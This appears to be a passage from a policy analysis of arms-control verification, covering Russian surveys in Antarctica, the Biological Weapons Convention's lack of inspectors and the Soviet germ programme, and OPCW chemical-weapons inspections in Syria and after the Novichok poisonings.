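Oil surveys come well before extraction and are much harder to tell from permitted research. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport* (2026), an investigation by the South African news outlet, describes a paper that Russia submitted to the treaty's annual meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026. According to the paper, a Rosgeo ship, the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, carried out seismic and other surveys in two areas of the Southern Ocean during the 2024–25 season. One was off Marie Byrd Land,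 the part of the continent that no state claims.

During that season the ship's tracking signals placed it in the Baltic. Daily Maverick infers that it was broadcasting a false position. An Estonian official had confirmed a similar case in September 2024. According to minutes of a 2019 meeting at the Rosgeo subsidiary that runs the ship, an earlier expedition aimed to assess the region's "mineral resource potential". The minutes list almost the same methods as the Hiroshima paper. Russia maintains that the surveys are scientific research, which the Protocol allows.

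A geologist and an oil company can use the same seismic equipment on the same stretch of seabed, which is the problem of distinguishability that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Openness is a more useful test of whether a survey is scientific, because the treaty requires states to announce expeditions in advance and, as far as practicable, to make scientific results freely available. Hiding a ship's position is hard to reconcile with those rules. Inspectors may be of little help, because the treaty lets them inspect ships only where the ships load or unload cargo or people in Antarctica, which a survey vessel might never do.

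The other parties have been slow to respond even to what they know. In its own reports, the Rosgeo subsidiary describes searching for oil and gas almost every year since 1998. Under the Protocol, any party can take a dispute about the mining ban to binding arbitration if the parties consult for a year without agreeing on how to resolve it. In Hiroshima, no state submitted a paper about the surveys. Governments have been bolder outside the meetings. Britain's latest Antarctic strategy has a chapter on countering mining, and in February 2026 the chair of the US Senate's foreign relations committee accused Russia of violating Antarctic law. The surveys extract nothing, but they could help Russia start extraction sooner if it ever decided to drill.

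China's interests are broader. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026), from the Polish research centre OSW, identifies fishing as China's main economic interest in Antarctica for now and suggests that China may turn to minerals after 2048. OSW also says that Chinese research facilities there play an important role in China's rivalry with the United States in space. Such facilities could have both civilian and military uses, and an inspector who sees an antenna may not be able to tell who will use its data.

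In 2025 China announced plans to build a summer research base in Marie Byrd Land, and Russia to expand an old station there. The treaty allows both plans if the work is peaceful. In 2026 the chief executive of a space telecommunications company publicly urged President Trump to claim the same territory, which Article IV forbids. The freeze on claims does less to discourage a race for territory if governments begin to doubt that it will last.

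### How one voting rule protects and obstructs

A separate body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources, manages fishing in the Southern Ocean. Its members are 26 countries and the European Union, and like the consultative parties they decide by consensus. In 2009 they promised to create a network of marine reserves. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, reports that they have created only two in the 17 years since. In October 2026 they failed to agree on a new one for the tenth year in a row.

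China and Russia have blocked most proposals for Antarctic marine reserves for about 15 years, according to Walters' *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (2026). Daily Maverick's *Antarctica's 'first political prisoner'* (2025) describes a document, obtained from Ukraine's ambassador to Australia, that alleges Russia charged a Ukrainian marine biologist with treason for threatening its Antarctic interests. In 2026, China proposed its own reserve, and Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026) reports that members agreed to hold extra talks on a reserve off the Antarctic Peninsula before the 2027 session.

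Consensus favours whatever rule is already in place. A single state among the 26 can keep the mining ban in force, and a single objector can also keep fishing legal in most of the Southern Ocean. If each of the 26 had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to lift the mining ban, the chance that all of them would agree would be only about 6 per cent. A new marine reserve with the same level of support among the commission's 27 members would have about the same chance. Real governments can bargain for one another's votes, so the odds aren't fixed, and the commission's members did agree on a large reserve in the Ross Sea in 2016. The consensus requirement has also stalled review conferences of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

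Because restraint requires unanimous support, it is important to agree on it early, before any state has much to lose. The mining ban came before there was an Antarctic mining industry to defend, whereas the proposed reserves would restrict fleets that already fish for krill, the small crustaceans that much of the region's wildlife eats. The ban's lack of an end date also matters. If the negotiators in Madrid had made it renewable every ten years, one state could have ended it by withholding consent.

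Existing fishing limits can still work during a deadlock. The krill fishery reached its catch limit on 12 August 2026 and had to close more than three months early, for the second year running, as Walters (2026) reports in *The krill crisis*.

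## Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, unlike the Antarctic Treaty, which lets inspectors go anywhere on a continent where few governments wanted to cheat. The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then, while a member, secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

### Why Nixon ended the American programme

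On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce.

The US Army had worked on these weapons since 1943, with laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and later a factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas. It had prepared anthrax and tularaemia to kill people, other agents to make them too ill to fight, and fungi to destroy wheat and rice. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, aircraft released live agents upwind of barges carrying monkeys and infected many of the animals. In 1970 consultants to the World Health Organization estimated that 50 kilograms of anthrax, sprayed from an aircraft upwind of a city of 500,000 people, could kill 95,000 of them.

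Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review in the spring of 1969. Congress was already uneasy, partly because thousands of sheep had died the year before near an army nerve gas testing site in Utah. A panel of the president's science advisers recommended ending the offensive programme. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, made a similar case to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using germ weapons, but Laird sided with the scientists.

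The scientists argued that the United States had little use for the weapons, not that the weapons would fail. Germs take days to make anyone ill, so they can't stop an advancing army, and a change of wind can carry them to the wrong people. In his statement, Nixon mentioned the weapons' "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The country also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would use those if anyone attacked the United States with germs.

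Weaker states might want biological weapons, because few of them could afford a nuclear arsenal but many could one day afford a germ-weapons plant, especially if American research had already solved the hard problems. The United States therefore stood to lose if these weapons became common, and its own programme was making that more likely. Because this reasoning held whatever the Soviet Union did, Nixon's decision is a case of parallel restraint.

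### What the convention requires

Britain had proposed a separate ban on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical weapons in the same treaty, but dropped this demand in 1971. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its main terms are short:

- Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also forbids weapons designed to deliver them.
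- Article II requires members to destroy whatever they have or divert it to peaceful uses.
- Article III forbids them to help anyone else acquire such weapons.
- Article VI lets a member that suspects a violation complain to the United Nations Security Council, which may investigate.
- Article X promises cooperation in peaceful biology.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of germ weapons in war, though many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind.

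The convention created no inspectorate or permanent organisation, and it didn't require members to declare their laboratories. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation of a complaint under Article VI, so the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could each block an investigation of themselves. The ban also depends on purpose. A state may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and an outsider would need to know a great deal about the laboratory to tell that from weapons work. Vaynman and Volpe put biology in their "dead zone" for this reason.

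American officials knew that they couldn't verify compliance with the convention. They accepted it because Nixon had already given up biological weapons, so it required no further concession from the United States, and because they thought a Soviet violation would make little military difference.

### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet Union signed on the first day and soon expanded its weapons work. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, had persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. In the early 1970s the government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. Its institutes tried, among other things, to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics. The Ministry of Defence kept its older laboratories, including a virus centre at Zagorsk near Moscow.

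About 60,000 people may have worked in the network at its peak. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that one factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make 300 tonnes of anthrax within ten months of an order to mobilise. That would be enough for 6,000 attacks of the size the World Health Organization's consultants had imagined. Much of the programme's strength was in standby capacity like this. Because such a factory could switch to anthrax in wartime, the Soviet Union had a short breakout time without keeping a large stockpile that others could find.

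Managers gave junior staff a cover story about civilian medicine, and gave those who saw more of the work a second one about defence against foreign germ weapons. Many of the diplomats who defended the Soviet record abroad probably did not know the truth. American satellites could photograph the buildings, but the photographs could not show what was growing in the fermenters inside.

### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

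On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died in the following weeks. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB removed hospital records. When the United States asked about the outbreak in March 1980, the Soviet government gave the same explanation.

The Soviet account was hard to disprove from abroad, because livestock in the region sometimes get anthrax and people can catch it by eating them. Meselson, who had argued for Nixon's decision, considered it plausible during the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city to check.

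Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. In 42 cases they had found bleeding in the lymph nodes and tissue between the lungs, which is typical of people who have breathed in spores. Tainted meat would mainly have damaged the gut.

Meselson's team also interviewed survivors and the families of the dead to find out where each victim had been on 2 April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south from the military laboratory for about four kilometres. Sheep and cattle had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April but not on most of the days around it. The team published these findings in *Science* in 1994 and estimated that the laboratory had released less than a gram of spores.

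Establishing the cause of an outbreak in a city of more than a million people took 15 years, and the team could do it only because the government that had hidden the evidence no longer existed.

### The defectors and the Russian admission

Sverdlovsk gave Western governments grounds for suspicion. The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention in January 1984, according to the U.S. State Department (2025), but it had little idea of the programme's size. That changed in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the network. By then the convention had been in force for 14 years.

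Britain and the United States raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990, because they valued their other agreements with him and did not want to embarrass him at home. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The hosts had cleaned up and avoided many questions, but they couldn't hide the large fermenters or the chambers for testing aerosols, and the visitors left convinced that the programme was offensive.

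In 1992 Alibek left for the United States. That April, Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, confirmed that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered an end to it. In May he told a Russian newspaper that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

No country had responded to the Soviet violation with a germ weapons programme of its own. The United States did not want such weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so the Soviet Union had been able to break the treaty without risking a new American programme. Nixon's reasons for giving up germ weapons made American restraint very stable, but they also left the treaty with almost no means of deterring the Soviet Union.

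### Why Moscow cheated

Many Soviet officials thought Nixon was lying. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the United States had hidden its programme, and that he changed his mind only when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991. He found abandoned buildings and laboratories that had long since been converted to other work.

American intelligence may have encouraged this belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that double agents had passed Moscow false reports of a secret American germ-weapons programme, apparently so that the Soviet Union would waste money trying to match it. If Garthoff is right, the operation helped to create the Soviet programme that later alarmed Washington. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of Nixon's order. The amount was tiny, but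 it would have looked bad to anyone who already suspected the Americans of cheating.

Disbelief can't be the whole explanation, though. A government that feared a hidden American programme had good reason to want inspections, yet for most of this period the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its own territory in almost any arms agreement. Alibek also says that after the 1991 tour his superiors wanted a report accusing the Americans whatever the delegation had found. (He is describing his own conversion to the American side, so some caution is in order.)

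Other motives were domestic. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whom Stalin favoured, had crippled Soviet genetics for decades, and biologists could use weapons funding to catch up. The armed forces gained new laboratories, and some generals thought the weapons would be useful in an all-out war with the West. How much each motive mattered is still uncertain. The records that might settle the question remain closed, and the U.S. State Department says Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme.

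Inspections might have weakened several of these motives. They would have made cheating riskier and given the United States a way to prove that it had ended its weapons program. Without them, a Soviet official who suspected that the American program was continuing had no reliable way to find out that he was wrong.

### Whether inspectors can check biology

Two attempts to add inspections followed. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites, starting with civilian ones. British and American teams went to former Biopreparat plants in 1993 and 1994. Russian teams made return visits, including to sites owned by the drug company Pfizer, and treated the visits as a search for an American programme. The process broke down when the three governments couldn't agree on terms for visiting military sites. In 2025 the U.S. State Department still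 described the main Russian military laboratories as inaccessible.

The second attempt involved every member of the convention. They began negotiating a binding protocol in 1995 and had a draft of about 200 pages by 2001. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, highest-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have made short visits to check the declarations, and could have investigated suspected violations at a member's request.

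In July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told other delegations that the United States would not accept the draft or any amended version of it. The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat. The same fermenter can make vaccine one week and anthrax the next, and a crew can sterilise it before inspectors arrive. A weapon can start from a single vial, so inspectors have no bulky material to count, unlike with plutonium. Inspections that found nothing might make a violator appear compliant. They would also expose drug companies' production methods and the gaps in honest states' defences against germs.

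Supporters replied that inspectors could find signs of a weapons programme without catching a germ in the fermenter. They could ask why a vaccine plant had bombproof walls, or why it bought far more nutrients than its vaccines required. Under the draft, the Soviet Union would have had to declare sites like Stepnogorsk and let visitors in, or hide them completely. Either choice would have made a programme with tens of thousands of staff harder to run. The ban on chemical weapons, in force since 1997, already used a similar mixture of declarations and visits.

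Iraq provides the best evidence that inspections can work. After the Gulf War of 1991 it denied having had any offensive germ programme. United Nations inspectors traced its purchases and found that it had imported tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, more than its hospitals could have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, and in August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted filling weapons with them. But the inspectors had needed four years, even with powers that the Security Council had imposed on a defeated country and that were far greater than those the protocol would have offered.

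The American objection about secrets also looked different a few weeks later, in September 2001, when the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The paper also reported that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do so, and was planning to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. The government described all this as defensive research, which the convention allows. Inspectors might have agreed, but they would have learned where American defences were weak, and a rival that saw the same evidence could easily have suspected a weapons programme. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe is especially severe in biology because defensive work can look so much like offensive work.

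### Which states the United States suspects today

The U.S. State Department concluded in April 2025 that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and are violating the convention. It believes Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. It cites costly renovations at the former virus centre at Zagorsk, now called Sergiyev Posad, as evidence of continued activity. It says North Korea can produce bacteria, viruses and toxins for military use and genetically engineer organisms.

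Its findings on China and Iran are weaker. It believes that China had a programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. It has no proof that China destroyed this programme, and it worries about Chinese military research on marine toxins. It thinks Iran could turn legitimate research into a weapons capability if its leaders ordered this, but doesn't know whether they have ordered anyone to keep that option ready.

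These are one government's judgements, and the published report gives little of the evidence behind them. In 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly declared that Iraq had an active germ-weapons programme. The department also defines a programme broadly, as any effort, approved by a country's leaders, to develop agents for potential use as weapons, so a state could have a programme without a usable weapon.

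The convention does little to resolve such suspicions. Since 1987 members have exchanged annual reports on their laboratories, but the reports are voluntary in practice and nobody checks them. More than 110 of the 186 members submitted one in 2024. North Korea last did so in 1990, when it said it had nothing to declare.

In 2022 Russia in turn accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine, and made the first complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

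### The talks that end in December 2026

At their 2022 review conference, the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention before the next one, in 2027. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, and decides by consensus. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference, said its main achievement was ending a 21-year deadlock.

The group was due to finish its report in December 2025 but did not, as CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) describes. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, at least informally. But no state is bound by its agreement to any part until all of them accept the whole, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie. On the first day of the August session, several delegations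 objected to paragraphs they had already accepted in informal talks.

Russia and Iran had raised objections at earlier sessions, and in August the United States questioned whether any verification arrangements could be legally binding. One of the hardest disputes was over exports rather than inspections. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others want to keep the right to refuse exports that might help someone make weapons.

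The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to reach agreement. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, urged delegates to adopt the report that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Bencini had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

Even if the convention's members adopted the draft, it would not provide for inspectors. It would create one body to advise on scientific developments and another to promote cooperation, and it would leave verification to a further working group. Members would still be discussing whether and how to check compliance more than 50 years after the convention came into force.

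### Why nobody has used germ weapons in a major war

No state is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since 1972. The convention can explain only part of this, because the same was true between 1945 and 1972, when both superpowers had programmes and no treaty forbade them. The last large attacks were Japan's in China during the Second World War, and by some accounts those of 1942 also infected thousands of Japanese soldiers.

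Poor military value probably explains most of this restraint. Commanders want weapons that work quickly and predictably, and nuclear powers have a more reliable way to threaten mass destruction. But the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and still thought germ weapons were worth a large, expensive programme. Low military value therefore explains the absence of attacks better than it explains the decision to give up the weapons.

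Fear of retaliation also matters. By January 1991 Iraq had filled more than 150 bombs and about 25 missile warheads with biological agents, but it used none of them in the Gulf War. The United States had threatened severe retaliation if Iraq used such weapons. Moral scruples are an unlikely reason for Iraq's restraint, since it had used poison gas against Iran and its own Kurdish population a few years earlier.

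The taboo against biological weapons shows in how governments talk about them. At the end of the 1950s, the American army ran a publicity campaign for chemical and biological weapons. Today no government admits to having biological weapons, while several parade their nuclear missiles. This secrecy makes violations hard to find, but it also makes the weapons less useful, because a state can't openly threaten an enemy with something it denies having. The taboo is older than the convention, though a nearly universal legal ban has surely strengthened it.

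The convention may have done most to stop the weapons from spreading. CBW Events credits it with a major part in keeping them less common than many people feared. This is plausible, since the treaty gives officials who oppose such a programme a strong argument and lets governments with little interest in the weapons renounce them easily. It is hard to prove, because most members would never have built any even without the treaty. The treaty worked poorly where governments were strongly tempted by the weapons. The Soviet Union violated it, and so did South Africa, which joined in 1975 and started a small secret programme in the early 1980s.

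If states have refrained from biological weapons mainly because the weapons have little military value, advances in biology could weaken that restraint. An agent that acted faster, or one that spared people whom the attacker had vaccinated, would tempt more governments. In August 2026 the chair of the working group pointed to reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Guterres gave a similar warning in December, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

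The world survived the Soviet violation partly because nobody decided to use the weapons it produced. It was also lucky that the germ that escaped at Sverdlovsk was anthrax, which hardly ever spreads from one person to another. The Soviet programme also worked on smallpox, which does. In 1971, before the convention existed, ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, and three died. A former Soviet deputy health minister later blamed a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea. Doctors stopped the outbreak by quarantining the town and vaccinating about 50,000 people.

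## Chemical weapons: a ban with inspectors

Chemical weapons have many of the military drawbacks of biological ones, and troops with masks and protective suits can survive them. But the ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in April 1997, has a permanent inspectorate. Comparing the two treaties gives only a rough idea of what inspectors add, because chemical weapons are also easier to inspect. An army needs tonnes of nerve gas to fight with it, along with factories, bunkers and shells, whereas a biological weapon can start from a single vial.

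### How members check one another

Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. As with germs, the ban depends on purpose, so any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone uses it to kill or harm people through its toxicity. The ban therefore covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, but it can't remove dual-use chemicals such as chlorine, which can be used in bombs but is also used legally to treat water.

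The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, does the checking. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) describes its main tools:

- **Declarations.** Each member lists its weapons, its weapons factories and the civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Three schedules rank these chemicals, from those with little or no peaceful use to those that industry makes in bulk.
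- **Routine inspections.** Inspectors visit declared weapons sites and civilian plants to see whether the declarations are accurate.
- **Trade limits.** Members may not trade chemicals on the first two schedules with countries outside the convention.
- **Challenge inspections.** Any member can demand a search of any site in another member's territory at short notice.

The trade limits make membership worthwhile even for a government that cares little about chemical weapons. The American chemical industry supported ratification in 1997, partly because its firms would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out. Non-members also lose more trade as more countries join. The convention now has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined (Israel has signed but not ratified). North Korea is the most worrying of these, since South Korea believes the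 North has thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons.

The chemical industry also accepted the kind of visits that the Bush administration later rejected for biology. In 2025 inspectors made 200 visits to civilian plants in 39 countries, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). These inspectors work for an international body rather than a rival government, so they are close to the independent inspector that Coe and Vaynman suggest.

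### The destruction of declared stocks

Eight states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the total. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, and OPCW (2023) confirmed that no declared stockpiles were left. Fourteen states had also declared 97 weapons factories, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful uses.

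Inspectors watched the destruction of chemical weapons for 26 years. They spent 236,150 working days at 46 destruction plants, according to *Destruction*, a page from India's national authority for the convention.

The two states with the largest stockpiles missed the deadline for destroying them. The convention gave them ten years and allowed a five-year extension, which ran out in 2012. Uzumcu (2024), who led the OPCW at the time, recalls that there was no legal basis for extending it again. After long and sometimes fierce debates, the members let the work continue in return for more transparency. They could be lenient because inspectors could see the stocks shrinking, so nobody had to wonder whether a late state was cheating.

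Inspections were only part of the reason the two powers destroyed their chemical weapons. Both already wanted to be rid of most of them, because they had nuclear arms and the old shells were leaking and expensive to guard. Congress ordered the US Army to destroy most of its stock in 1985, and in 1990 the two governments agreed to stop production. The inspectors gave other governments good evidence that 40,000 tonnes of Russian chemical weapons no longer exist, whereas nobody outside Russia can say what became of the Soviet germ weapons.

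This proof covers only the weapons that states declared. Some weapons are also still in the ground. By January 2026 Japan had destroyed about 149,000 of the 174,000 declared chemical munitions its army left behind in China.

### Syria's attacks after joining

In August 2013 rockets carrying sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Western governments blamed President Bashar al-Assad, who blamed the rebels fighting him. The United States threatened air strikes. Syria then joined the convention under pressure from Washington and Moscow, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In this case the great powers enforced the ban, using the treaty's rules and inspectors.

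At first it worked well. Syria declared 27 factories and more than 1,300 tons of chemicals, and foreign ships carried the chemicals away during a civil war. Inspectors later verified that everything Syria had declared was destroyed.

But the attacks continued. A joint team from the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that Syrian forces had dropped chlorine on towns in 2014 and 2015, and that the government was responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 that killed more than 80 people. Syria denied the accusations, and Russia called the evidence unsound and vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. In 2018 the convention's members outvoted Russia and gave the OPCW its own team to identify attackers in Syria.

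In 2020 that team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The team later blamed the air force for a chlorine attack on Douma in April 2018. Syria and Russia said rescue workers had staged that attack. In its fifth report, in January 2026, the team concluded that a helicopter under air force control had dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 people.

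The formal penalty was mild. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites used for the March 2017 attacks. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its right to vote and some of its other rights. They could also refer a case to the United Nations Security Council, but Russia had already used its veto there to block sanctions.

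The harsher punishment came from outside the treaty. The United States bombed Syria after the attacks on both Khan Shaykhun and Douma (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*), and Britain and France joined the second set of strikes. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after that. It is hard to know whether the bombing was the reason, because by then Assad had also retaken the rebel suburbs around Damascus.

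Assad kept cheating because he was fighting for survival, chlorine was cheap and easy to get, and gas could drive people out of shelters that ordinary bombs didn't reach. Losing Syria's vote in The Hague mattered little by comparison. Unlike the nuclear powers, he was strongly tempted by these weapons.

### What inspectors found once Assad had gone

The OPCW doubted Syria's declaration almost from the start. Since 2014 its staff have raised 26 issues with it, some involving large quantities of nerve agent or munitions. Assad's government kept amending the declaration while denying that it was hiding anything. Only seven issues have been resolved, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

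Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. UN Geneva (2026) reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. More than 100 other places may also have been involved in the programme.

It therefore took more than 12 years to find hidden munitions in Syria, even though inspectors were there for much of that time. It took 15 years to establish the truth about Sverdlovsk, where there were no inspectors, and in both cases investigators needed the old government to fall first. But OPCW staff were publicly reporting gaps in Syria's declaration within about a year of receiving it, whereas the West learned the scale of the Soviet germ programme only from a defector. The inspectors in Syria raised well-founded suspicions early but couldn't prove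 them while Assad controlled the sites.

In response to the discovery, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself", according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The new Syrian government has generally cooperated, but in January 2026 inspectors arrived at a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Officials said somebody had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier.

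Destruction has begun. Inspectors verified in August 2026 that 42 aerial bombs had been destroyed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). The first missile was destroyed in November, Shatta (2026) reported for the Syrian state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that a completely accurate declaration will ever be possible. Money is also a problem because the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

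### Novichok, Navalny and the war in Ukraine

In March 2018, about five months after Russia destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter collapsed in the English city of Salisbury. British government scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the identification but did not say who had made the poison. The Skripals survived. That summer Dawn Sturgess died after her partner, who lived in nearby Amesbury, found a perfume bottle containing the same agent.

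British police charged three Russian military intelligence officers, and in December 2025 a public inquiry concluded that President Putin had authorised the attack. Russia denied involvement and proposed a joint investigation, which the Executive Council voted down. More than 20 countries together expelled about 150 Russian diplomats, and Russia expelled a similar number in return.

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in August 2020. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok in his samples, and the OPCW confirmed a nerve agent of that type. Russia said it saw no evidence of a crime. The European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on six Russian officials and a state chemical institute.

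Navalny recovered, returned to Russia and died in prison in February 2024. The Russian authorities said he died of natural causes. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison first found in a South American frog. The OPCW's head replied that using any toxic chemical to kill someone violates the convention, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

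None of this shows that the destruction of Russia's 40,000 tonnes was a sham, because an assassin needs only a tiny amount of poison, which a small laboratory can make and inspectors counting shells would not find. The convention is much better at preventing arsenals than at preventing murders. The world can live with that weakness if the worst violation is a poisoning, terrible as that is for the victims, but the same weakness would matter far more for a weapon that was as easy to hide and could kill millions.

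Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemicals as weapons in their war. The OPCW has confirmed that several samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas. The convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. In 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and imposed sanctions. Russia denies the accusation. It has requested its own OPCW visit and was still discussing the terms with the organisation's staff in March 2026.

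The OPCW hasn't said who used the gas. Its power to name attackers covers only Syria, and members would have to vote to extend it to any other country. Its staff also can't open an investigation on their own. In March 2026, when the OPCW's head discussed alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, he said the staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative".

### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

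On paper, challenge inspections are the Chemical Weapons Convention's strongest tool. Under Article IX, the accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and it has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the search only if three-quarters of its members (31 of 41) vote to do so within 12 hours. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, a single permanent member of the Security Council can block an investigation.

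No member has ever used this power, even when it suspected a violation. For years the United States accused Iran of violating the convention, but it never requested a search. Britain didn't request one after the Salisbury poisoning, and no member requested one in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one in April 2018 instead of bombing.

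One reason is that a search can easily fail. Inspectors may reach the country within hours, but the accused state can then keep them out of the site for up to 108 more hours. That is plenty of time to move some flasks, though it may not be enough to dismantle a factory. The state can also shield equipment and papers that it says have nothing to do with chemical weapons.

An accuser is worse off if inspectors find nothing, because the suspect can then say that they cleared it. Suppose the accuser gains 1 if inspectors find proof and loses 2 if they don't. Requesting an inspection then makes sense only if the chance of finding proof is above two-thirds. A government might be 90 per cent sure that a rival is cheating, but if it thinks inspectors would find evidence of real cheating only 60 per cent of the time, the chance of finding proof is 54 per cent. It will probably keep its suspicions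 to itself or leak them to a newspaper.

The accuser also has to explain its suspicions, which may expose a spy or a method of surveillance. The accused might demand a search in return, and the council can consider making the accuser pay for an abusive request. Governments have alternatives, such as private talks, sanctions or, for a few of them, air strikes. In Syria, inspectors already had access under special decisions of the OPCW and the Security Council, so a formal challenge might have added little except a clearer refusal from Syria.

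The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred someone. A government planning a secret factory has to allow for a search, which makes the factory harder to run. There is no good way to measure this effect, and the threat must have weakened as serious accusations repeatedly passed without a request for an inspection. Each year without a request also makes the first one look more hostile. This matters for proposals to use challenge inspections elsewhere, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) for finding hidden AI chips.

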